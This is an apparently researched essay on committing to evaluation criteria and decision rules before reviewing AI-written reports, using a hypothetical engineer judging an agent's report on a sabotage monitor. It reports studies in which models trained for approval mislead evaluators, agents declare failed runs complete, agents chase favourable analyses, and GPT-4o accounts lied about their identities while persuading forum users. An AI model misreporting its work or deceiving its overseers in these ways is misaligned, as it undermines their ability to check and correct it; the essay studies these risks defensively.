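# Fixing evaluation criteria before seeing AI outputs as a defence against persuasion

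## What does it mean to fix the criteria first?

A reviewer fixes the criteria first by writing down what a piece of work has to achieve, and what score is good enough, before reading it. This is a form of precommitment, a choice that limits what one can do or decide later. Scientists do something similar when they register the plan of a study before they know its results. People must now approve or reject long documents written by AI systems, and fixing the criteria first is a possible defence against being persuaded by those documents.

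Suppose a company asks an AI agent whether a new monitoring tool reliably catches sabotage by other AI agents. After a week of work, the agent returns a well-written forty-page report, in which it concludes that the tool works and recommends switching it on. It also answers the obvious objections and explains why two awkward results do not matter. One engineer has to accept or reject the report by Friday. She did not run the experiments, she knows less about the statistics than the agent does, and her team very much wants the tool to work.

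Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked the papers' original authors to review the results. The reviewers rejected both. But they had two advantages that the engineer lacks: they had spent months on the same questions, and the agents wrote badly. One reviewer called the prose "dense and heavily hedged". The other caught an agent concluding from only a few failed tests that no test of that kind could work. A reader new to the subject would probably have found this mistake harder to see in clear, confident prose.

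### Why the engineer's job is hard

Some work is easy to check even for a person who could not have done it, such as code that either passes its tests or fails them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls such tasks crisp, and calls tasks fuzzy when reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. The paper is mainly concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically wrong. The engineer may well face one. Counting how often the tool caught sabotage in the experiments is simple, but it takes judgement to decide whether those experiments resemble the sabotage that the company should fear, and most of the forty pages are arguments about that question.

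Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, also expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents also make errors that no human colleague would make, so reviewers do not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce research faster than people can read it. Bowkis and colleagues support these claims with arguments rather than measurements, and the claims concern AI safety research in particular.

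Some evidence for this comes from *ScientistCrew* (2026), a paper about a team of AI agents that writes research papers. People audited five of the finished AI-written papers by hand. In one, they checked 189 numbers and found no errors, but one of the paper's 38 claims was wrong. Across all five, the numbers were almost always right, and the remaining errors were claims about a wider range of methods or settings than the study had covered. Five papers is a small sample, but an engineer who spent her week checking the figures in such a report would be reassured by their accuracy and could miss the overly broad claims.

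She also can't rely on the agent to flag its own failures. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites a study of ten models in which 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI outputs seem to be improving faster in appearance than in quality, especially where checking is difficult. This is one researcher's experience, mostly with two Anthropic models that newer ones have since replaced. The researcher gives a 70% chance that the behaviour will shrink greatly within a year, but is less hopeful about tasks that are very hard to check.

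The agent may also have reached its conclusion selectively, in which case the engineer reads only about the analysis it kept. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) presents suggestive evidence that agents sometimes run more analyses, or choose different ones, until the results support what they initially expected.

The underlying problem is that people want AI help most where expert human judgement is scarce or unreliable, yet they need human judgement to know whether the help is any good. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe this as a potential trap. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with a chatbot answered hard questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. They suggest that part of the gain may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise going with the model. That works while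 people know things that the model does not, but it would not help the engineer, who would end up going with the model on nearly everything.

### What depends on her approval

Her verdict may be used in training, since developers train models partly on human ratings of their outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Automatic checks can replace these ratings in mathematics and coding, but the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that human feedback remains necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats having a supervisor less capable than the system as a central difficulty for such training. If raters reward reports that are convincing but wrong, training will produce more of them.

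A favourable rating is a poor stand-in for correctness. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model several sets of instructions and tested how accurate its answers stayed when a simulated user kept pushing back. It scored 81.9% when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree and validate. Participants in the accompanying user studies nevertheless rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They were rating a conversation partner, not marking its answers, so the result does not directly show that people would reach false verdicts on reports.

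The engineer's approval also serves as a check before use, because the tool goes live if they say yes. European law relies on this kind of check. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on them. The rules for one large group of these systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. Bowkis and colleagues consider the highest-stakes case, in which people approve a new AI model for release based on AI-written safety research. Wrongly approving the model could put a dangerous system into use before anyone finds the mistake.

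A company could have another model do the reviewing. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews of journal articles were better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. But as long as a person makes the final decision, that person must decide whether to believe an AI-written review, which brings back much of the problem.

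### Three routes to a wrong yes

Suppose the report is wrong and the engineer accepts it. One explanation is that the argument persuaded her, which can happen even if she didn't want the conclusion to be true. In her review *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) notes that strong arguments can make people accept conclusions they dislike. Experiments are needed to find out how often a model's arguments have this effect on evaluators.

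Another explanation is motivated acceptance, which means accepting work because one wants it to be good and finding the reasons afterwards. According to Kunda, people look for a justification that would convince a neutral observer, and they reach the conclusion they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They feel objective throughout, but their search is biased because they recall the facts that help their case and not the ones that hurt it. A well-argued report makes this search very short because it supplies justifications the engineer would otherwise have had to construct.

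*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists material rewards and saving effort among the possible triggers of such reasoning, along with threats to a person's identity. It leaves open whether these practical goals are enough alone or matter only when a person's self-image is also involved. If they are enough, a reviewer who faces three days of checking has a motive to find the report sound, even if she does not care about the tool.

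Or she may simply have gone along with it. Overreliance means following an AI's answer when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is an attitude. The paper connects it with fluent and confident text, lack of time, and automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct. Read broadly, the term also covers people misled by an argument, so cases with no argument need to be considered separately.

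Anthropic, the company that develops the model Claude, has measured that case. Its coding tool, Claude Code, could ask the user's permission before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the tool. Partway through each session, a permission request for a clearly dangerous command interrupted a harmless-looking routine. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automated check. The testers also had less to lose than real users, because they were not working on their own projects. Real users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Most requests are probably safe, which accounts for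 part of the difference, but people also seem to check some kinds of output more carefully than others.

The three routes look alike from outside because each ends with the engineer accepting the report. Two thought experiments help to tell them apart. If the engineer would still accept the recommendation without the report's arguments, those arguments were not the cause. If an equally informed reviewer whose team has no interest in the tool would reject the full report, the engineer's wishes were probably the cause. Real cases will often mix all three routes, and Hutmacher and colleagues say that telling whether motivation or some other process produced a given biased judgement is still an unsolved problem in the field.

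### What a reviewer can settle beforehand

Some older evidence suggests that timing matters. Kunda describes experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people reasoned more carefully if they expected to have to justify their judgements to others. Learning of this after they had seen the information made no difference, even if they had not yet given a judgement. The experiments concerned accountability rather than criteria, so they offer only a hint that a step taken before reading can have an effect that the same step taken later does not.

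The engineer could **fix the criteria** by writing down, before she opens the report, the qualities she will judge it on. For example, she might write that the test cases must include sabotage by an agent that knows about the monitor, and that the report must compare the tool with the one already in use.

She could **fix the decision rule**, meaning the weights and the pass mark that turn her marks into a yes or a no. People often fix the criteria without fixing this rule. The reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues marked each paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gave a separate overall score from 1 to 6. The study describes no formula that ties the overall score to the four marks. Without one, a reviewer who keeps to the fixed criteria can still choose any overall score.

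She could **record an answer of her own**, for instance that the tool probably catches about half of all sabotage attempts, and compare it with the report's answer later. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay on human checks of automated grading, recommends grading before seeing the machine's score rather than correcting that score afterwards, because people who see the score first tend to stay close to it. The essay also warns that unaided grading of long, complicated answers is slow and inconsistent, and the engineer may know too little for her own answer to be worth much. Setting criteria requires less knowledge, because she can say what evidence would convince her without knowing how the evidence will turn out.

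And she could ask a colleague to **hide information** from her, such as who or what wrote the report. Kirgis and colleagues list it as a weakness of their study that reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. Naveed and Fain combined hiding with fixed criteria. An AI model scored their participants' emails against a published scale, without being told which version of the assistant had helped or whether each email was a first or final draft. But a colleague can't hide the report's arguments from the engineer, because her job is to assess them.

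In the following sections, "the defence" means fixing both the criteria and the decision rule. A private answer and hidden authorship appear mainly as alternatives or additions to it.

### Scores, overrides and errors

A rubric is a written list of criteria, each with instructions for scoring it. An item score is the mark a reviewer gives on one criterion. Suppose the engineer's rubric has four criteria, each marked from 0 to 4. Before reading, she sets the weights below and a pass mark of 22 points out of 32.

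| Criterion | Weight | Item score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence supports the main claim | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| The comparison with the existing tool is fair | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Someone else could repeat the experiments | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| The writing is clear | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **19** |

The report fails. Now suppose she had fixed the four criteria but chosen the weights after reading. Impressed by the writing, she decides that all four matter equally and gives each a weight of 2. Her item scores are the same, but they now add up to 22, and the report passes. She could defend equal weights if asked. This is why the decision rule needs its own name.

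If she keeps the original weights, sees the total of 19 and accepts the report anyway, that is an override, meaning a decision that departs from the decision rule. Article 14 uses the same word for a person's power to set aside an AI system's output, which is nearly the opposite of an engineer setting aside her own rule to accept a report.

The value of fixing the criteria first depends on two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed work that reviewers accept, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound work they reject. If a team reviews 100 reports, 40 of them flawed, and accepts 10 of the flawed ones, its false acceptance rate is 25%. If it rejects 6 of the 60 sound reports, its false rejection rate is 10%. The testers in Anthropic's experiment let through 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands, a false acceptance rate of about 86%.

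Either rate means little alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything never accepts a flawed report. In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents had a second AI process review each draft, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. Its reviews agreed with the human experts, who also rejected the papers, but the sample contained no good paper, so the study could not establish whether the AI reviewer was judging quality or would have rejected anything.

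Measuring either rate also requires knowing which reports are flawed, which is often disputed in research. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent some papers to two separate committees, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting an error, as Anthropic did, or by using questions with known answers.

Few experiments have tested fixed criteria on AI work directly, so much of the relevant evidence comes from studies of how model arguments sway evaluators, experiments on hiring, the record of preregistration in science, and research on how people hold themselves to their own plans. The recent studies closest to the engineer's situation compare the criteria people write before reading AI outputs with the ones they write afterwards.

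## How easily does a model's argument sway the people judging it?

In the experiments closest to the engineer's position, people mark a model's work and the experimenters already know whether it is right. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge answers to questions about long passages. They saw two possible answers, along with the model's choice and its argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs instead. They had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

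The evaluators marked the models' work from before and after further training, without knowing which was which. The training rewarded output that people would be likely to approve. The models became hardly any better at the tasks, but their work became harder to judge. On the reading questions, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. On the programs, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The rise was smaller, from 40.8% to 48.2%, for a second version of the reading model that learned from the general preferences of chatbot users.

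On reading questions that the first model got wrong both before and after training, the false acceptance rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Each question had only two options, so the model must have given the same wrong answer both times and changed only its argument. Judging by the evaluators' feedback, the arguments after training cherry-picked or invented evidence and contained subtle errors of reasoning. Some of the programs written after training were wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote.

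Three minutes is very little time for a passage of several thousand words, and the models were tiny by current standards. The study shows that training for approval can make errors more convincing, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is today. Later training experiments have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises two from 2026 in which models argued against each other and another model judged. Wells and colleagues found that this training made answers to mathematical problems more accurate, but the models also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that it led to less gaming of the score than a standard method of training on AI feedback.

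### Checking an answer that one has already seen

The two experiments by Recchia and colleagues suggest that whether more time makes people harder to sway depends on what they do with it.

In the first experiment, 192 participants each answered four questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers. On their own, participants got 55% right. They then questioned a model for as long as they liked, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and gave a final answer. Those who did only this got 69% right, less than the 75% the model scored alone.

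The other half of the participants first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. They reached 73%, and the researchers found no clear overall benefit from the arguments. These participants did better on the questions where the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and on another measure their stated probabilities were less accurate.

In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer although the model had got the question wrong beforehand. In 40 of these, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself or had worked out the answer by asking the question in several ways. In another 20, the model supported the right answer this time. The engineer could question her agent in the same way, but its report is less likely to contain contradictions for her to catch, since the agent has had a week to make the text consistent.

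In the second experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions from the same four fields over several weeks. For each question they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, gave a second estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and gave a final one. Half of them also received AI-written questions to guide their research. The guidance didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. Experts reviewed the guidance for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

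Recchia and colleagues also found that people's confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and rose again after they had done their research, even when the answer was wrong. One participant explained that they had found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and so concluded that the AI must be right.

Some of this is sensible, because failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence in an answer's favour. But useful research should, on average, lower people's confidence in wrong answers, and here it raised it. The research did have some value, since people moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. The main doubt is whether GPT-4's answers caused the whole rise. GPT-4 got only twelve questions wrong, and everyone who did the research saw its answer first, so part of the rise may come from misleading material online. Either way, a day spent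 looking for support for the report's claims could leave the engineer surer of a wrong conclusion.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

A reviewer can also decline to give a verdict. If the engineer can't tell whether the report is sound, she can say so, and the tool stays off until someone finds out. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether AI advice affects this choice. Participants faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose these details because the model they used nearly always got them wrong.

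In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask for the AI's answer declined 3%. In the third experiment, which also recorded confidence, access to AI cut the rate of correct answers from 28% to 10% while average confidence rose from 30 to 76.

Marcoccia and colleagues then tested whether money would make people more careful. A right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents, and declining cost nothing, so answering made sense only when a person was more likely to be right than wrong. When the experimenters reminded people of these stakes before every question, those with access to AI asked for advice less often (4.5 times in six questions, down from 5.3). Their rate of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, and they declined 8% of the questions, up from 2%. People without AI declined 41% under the same stakes. The pattern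 was much the same in the last experiment, where the advice appeared on the screen whether people wanted it or not.

These questions make AI advice look worse than it usually is. People who have found AI reliable elsewhere have good reason to answer more questions when they can consult it, but the participants had no sense that these particular answers were guesses. Ten cents is also a small stake compared with a reviewer's job or reputation. Marcoccia and colleagues describe related work by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted an AI that made mistakes also became less accurate and more confident, and incentives did not remove the effect.

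### Hearing one side or two

The report the engineer reads argues for one conclusion, so she is like a judge who hears only one side. Some researchers propose debate instead, where two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Their experiments are useful here mainly for the comparison group, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges ruled on factual claims about the disease, discussed them with GPT-4o, and ruled again. After a debate, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. After a conversation with a single adviser, which argued for a randomly chosen side, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

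That small drop makes the adviser look almost harmless, but only because large effects in opposite directions cancelled out:

| Judge's first answer | Side the adviser argued | Correct at the end | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 89.6% | 135 |
| Right | Wrong | 49.3% | 140 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.7% | 83 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18.9% | 90 |

Judges who started out right gave up the correct answer about half the time when a wrong adviser argued against them. True arguments had an advantage, since a right adviser converted three-quarters of the judges who started out wrong. When the adviser was wrong, judges agreed with its position 39% of the time before the conversation and 63% afterwards. When it was right, they rejected its position only 16% of the time afterwards. An adviser that was usually right would therefore have raised the judges' average accuracy, but would still have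 misled many of them when it was wrong. Most useful AI systems are probably also right most of the time, and a good average score would hide how often they mislead judges when they are wrong.

Carro and colleagues published a similar comparison in October 2026. They ran five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few people know well, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and adviser. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy changed little after questioning a single adviser, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and it still got more than two in five questions wrong after the debate. Combining the verdicts of several judges and giving more weight to the confident ones worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges talk to each other after the debate did not improve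 accuracy further.

In both studies, two opposing arguments helped people more than one argument did. On this evidence, it would be worth the engineer asking a second agent to argue against the report, although she would still have to decide which agent to believe.

### Persuasion in conversation

The judges in these experiments were trying to find the right answer. Persuasion research usually tracks how far a conversation moves people's opinions, which is a looser measure, but its studies are much larger and give a better idea of what makes a model convincing.

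Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. In the first two experiments, AI shifted people's ratings by about 14 points compared with a chat about an unrelated subject. Ordinary members of the public shifted them by 4.7 points and elite competitive debaters by 8.3, even though the debaters had picked the topics, prepared for hours and were competing for cash prizes. After practising against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7 points at most. In the fourth experiment, AI also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, although each person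 could give at most £1.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the averages of 13 human and AI groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

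The correlation does not prove that claims cause persuasion. The restricted AI differed in both length and speed, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Still, a forty-page report contains far more claims than any of these conversations. But unlike Hackenburg's participants, the engineer can read at her own pace and look things up.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted their participants again. Among those who answered about the same policies 5 to 10 months after the conversation, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about opinions but less so about approvals, because a tool that an engineer was persuaded to approve will still be running after the argument's effect has faded.

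### Holding the model to the truth

If false claims persuade as well as true ones, a natural safeguard is to make the model stick to true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

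Standard GPT-4o, with permission to lie, raised participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. A version without the usual safeguards had similar effects. In both experiments, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them, and as containing more new information. How good an argument seems to readers is evidently a poor test of whether its conclusion is true.

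In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use accurate arguments. The share of false claims in its case for the conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points. Its ability to talk people out of the theories hardly changed. Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model, having to rely on facts, did not argue for the theory as instructed and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of what it had been before.

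It did this largely with true statements, choosing suggestive facts and omitting the context that would have explained them. Even in the second experiment, which had no instruction to be accurate, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points. The auditors of the AI-written papers in *ScientistCrew* found a milder version of this problem, in which nearly every number was right but some conclusions went too far. Checking each sentence of a report is worthwhile, but it won't show whether the conclusion follows or whether the agent left out something important.

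After a second conversation corrected the false claims one by one, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. But someone has to know which claims are false before correcting them, and finding that out is usually the reviewer's job.

Newer models differed widely. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to promote a theory, belief in it rose by 23.2 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory when asked to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. So a company can reduce the risk through its choice of model and instructions, but the engineer would have to trust that the model had followed those instructions.

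### From a changed opinion to a wrong verdict

A 12-point shift in opinion can change more or fewer than 12% of reviewers' verdicts on a flawed report, depending on how confident they are in it at the start and how confident they must be to accept it. Suppose reviewers' confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and they accept anything above 50. If the report's arguments add 12 points to everyone's confidence, those who started between 38 and 50 will change their verdict, which is 12% of them. If everyone starts between 20 and 60 and the threshold is 80, the same arguments will change no verdicts. If most reviewers start just below the threshold, the shift could change most verdicts. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI.

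How much an AI changes people's attitudes also doesn't always predict how much it changes their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, reports that conversations with AI made people over 10 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but that the effects on signing were uncorrelated with the effects on attitudes. Conversations full of information about the issue changed attitudes more than other conversations did, but didn't lead more people to sign.

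Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say whether they would share it. Arguments against the theories cut the share of people willing to post in support of them by 23.9 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro argued for the theories and raised private belief a good deal, but each raised the share willing to post by less than 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically clear. GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories, cut the share by 20.8 points. The researchers suggest that people are more careful when they might spread something false. Signing off a report is arguably more like publishing a post than holding a private opinion, because the engineer's name is on it. If so, opinion studies overstate how easily she would give way.

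The engineer may be easier to sway than participants in the opinion studies, who often knew something about the topic and had views of their own. The engineer may be unable to form a view of the statistics without the report's help. The models in those studies were also told to persuade, which may make them more convincing than an agent just writing up its results. But training for approval was enough to make Wen's models mislead people, even though nobody told them to.

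Opinion studies are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often reviewers will be wrong. Experiments with known answers are better for that, and they suggest that false acceptance rates of around 60% are possible when non-experts judge short pieces of work. An engineer who knows her field should do better, and a long report on an unsettled question should be harder to judge, but neither kind of study has measured the size of these differences.

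### Why the effect is hard to see outside the laboratory

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, doubts that laboratory results on persuasion mean much. He accepts that AI beats experts in experiments, but sees no sign of the mass persuasion those results would lead one to expect, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use these systems. His subtitle's explanation is that AIs can win a debate with you but "can't make you listen".

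Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar view with more hedging. He puts current AI between an average person and an average professional persuader, and says he trusts his overall impression of real-world effects more than the limited experimental evidence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects real-world influence to be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves point out that a 14-minute written conversation is hard to arrange with anyone who isn't paid to have it.

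This is a good argument about elections, but it applies poorly to reviewing. The main obstacle to persuasion in public life is that people ignore most of what others try to tell them. That obstacle is absent when an engineer is paid to review a report, because she has to read it and reach a decision.

A covert field experiment described by Linch fits this reply. Researchers in Zurich let GPT-4o post on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The model's accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98% of the forum's users did. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters who compared GPT-4o's written arguments with ones from the forum had placed the model at about the 78th percentile. The model therefore did better in a real setting, where people had agreed to listen, than an artificial test had suggested. However, the accounts also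 lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Invented life stories would be of little use in a report about a monitoring tool.

The reply depends on reviewers reading what they are supposed to read. The engineer has forty pages to review by Friday and may skim most of them. If so, the report's arguments will matter less than the habit of saying yes that Anthropic measured in its testers.

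## How could fixing criteria block persuasion?

A simple scoring model shows which parts of the engineer's decision the defence protects. It is only an illustration, since few reviewers reach a verdict by arithmetic. As in her earlier rubric, she multiplies each item score *s* (now from 0 to 10) by its weight *w* (the weights now add up to 1), and accepts the report if the total reaches the pass mark *T*:

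*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ ≥ *T*

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, grade AI answers automatically with the same weighted sum, but they score each criterion only as met or not met.

A persuasive report can lead the engineer to change the weights, raise the item scores, lower the pass mark, or refuse to follow the rule. Fixing the criteria and the rule in advance prevents only the changes to the weights and the pass mark, because she still has to choose the item scores after reading the report and then act on the total.

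Suppose a flawed report deserves 4 for evidence, 6 for completeness and 9 for clarity, and the pass mark is 6.

| | Evidence | Completeness | Clarity | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed beforehand | 0.6 × 4 | 0.2 × 6 | 0.2 × 9 | 5.4 | Reject |
| Weights chosen after reading | 0.3 × 4 | 0.3 × 6 | 0.4 × 9 | 6.6 | Accept |
| Weights fixed, evidence score talked up | 0.6 × 6 | 0.2 × 6 | 0.2 × 9 | 6.6 | Accept |

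If the engineer can choose any weights, the total can fall anywhere between her lowest and highest item scores, here 4 and 9. She can then pass any report that has at least one score above 6, and a well-written report has one for clarity.

With the weights fixed, the report is 0.6 short. A higher clarity score can't make up the difference, because even a perfect 10 adds only 0.2. But one extra point for evidence is enough, and so is a rise of 0.6 in all three scores. The defence therefore depends on the evaluator scoring the evidence without being swayed by the writing.

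Weights fixed in advance can also be bad. Yang and colleagues give an example in which all criteria count equally, and an answer that names the wrong capital of France beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Their method sets the weights from the question and the criteria, without using the answers. Its scores match human preferences better than equal weighting does.

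### The cost of choosing afterwards

An engineer who picks her weights after reading the outputs can defend a wide range of choices, because even experts disagree about weights. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with a five-person panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. On average, the two were weakly correlated (about 0.2). In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, the experts tended to give more weight to the criteria that the panel thought less necessary.

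Choosing criteria after seeing a report can make a flawed one more likely to be accepted. Suppose there are *m* defensible sets of criteria, and a flawed report passes each one independently with probability *p*. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. If *p* is 0.1, an engineer who fixed one set beforehand would accept 10% of flawed reports. One who kept looking for a set that the report passed would accept 41% with five sets to choose from, and 65% with ten. The same arithmetic applies when scientists choose among analyses after seeing their data.

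These figures are too high for most real cases because the sets are not independent. The sets often apply different weights to the same item scores, so a report that fails under one will usually do badly under the others. If all five sets always agreed, trying all of them would leave the figure at 10%, the same as trying one.

If the sets partly agree, the probability falls in between. For example, if a fifth of flawed reports are very polished and pass each set with probability 0.4, while the rest pass with probability 0.025, the average is still 0.1, but the chance that a flawed report passes at least one of five sets is 28%. The figure is lower still if the engineer stops before trying every set.

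Choosing criteria after seeing a report also makes a sound report more likely to be accepted. If a sound report passes each of five independent sets of criteria with probability 0.7, it will pass at least one of them 99.8% of the time. Fixing a single set in advance would then cut the false acceptance rate from 41% to 10%, but raise the false rejection rate from 0.2% to 30%. That may be worthwhile for a tool that is supposed to catch sabotage, but not for work where mistakes do little harm.

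### Why people find the criteria they need

The calculation assumes that the engineer searches, deliberately or not, for criteria that give the answer she wants. Kunda describes how people's search for a justification is biased in the rules they apply as well as the facts they recall.

Kunda describes an experiment she ran with Klein in which participants saw a man get a perfect score on a sample of history questions. Some expected him to be their partner in a quiz and others expected to play against him. Compared with his future partners, his future opponents rated his ability lower, thought luck mattered more, and expected the average student to do better at the task. But even they rated him above average, because a perfect score is hard to explain away completely.

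People can justify a verdict by changing how much weight they give each criterion, since "clarity matters more than I thought" sounds reasonable. In a study by Dunning and colleagues that Kunda cites, management students who rated themselves highly on a quality also tended to think it mattered more for success as an executive. This is a correlation, so the students may have held those beliefs for other reasons.

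People can also apply the same standard unevenly. Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. Both groups judged the methods of the study they disagreed with more harshly, and they gave respectable reasons, such as a small sample. However, the experimenters had supplied the criticisms. Before seeing them, participants in both groups moved towards the conclusion of whichever study they had just read.

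Kunda suggests that when people want both to be accurate and to reach a particular conclusion, thinking harder may just help them build a better case for the conclusion they want. She presents this as a conjecture that nobody had properly tested.

A job-choice experiment shows weights moving in this way. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 80 students how desirable various features of a job were and how much weight they gave to salary, holiday, office and commute. The students then chose between two offers, and most chose the one in a fun part of town. Afterwards, they rated the other features of their chosen job as more desirable than before and those of the rejected job as less desirable. The weights moved in the same direction for everything except salary.

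In a second experiment, the students had to put off deciding because one employer might soon disappear. Their ratings began to shift towards the job they preferred before they committed to it, although this early shift was clear only among students who leaned towards one of the two jobs.

All of these students had written down their weights before seeing the offers, but the weights still moved. The experiment did not require them to use the earlier numbers. A written list helps the engineer only if her decision rule uses it, though Simon and colleagues point out that a record of earlier preferences can at least show how far those preferences have moved.

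### Vague standards leave more room

People can justify a conclusion more easily when the standard can mean several things. Kunda reports that people are more likely to consider themselves above average on ambiguous traits, such as sensitivity, than on clear-cut ones, because each person can define an ambiguous trait as whatever they are good at. The tendency shrinks when experimenters ask them to use a specific definition.

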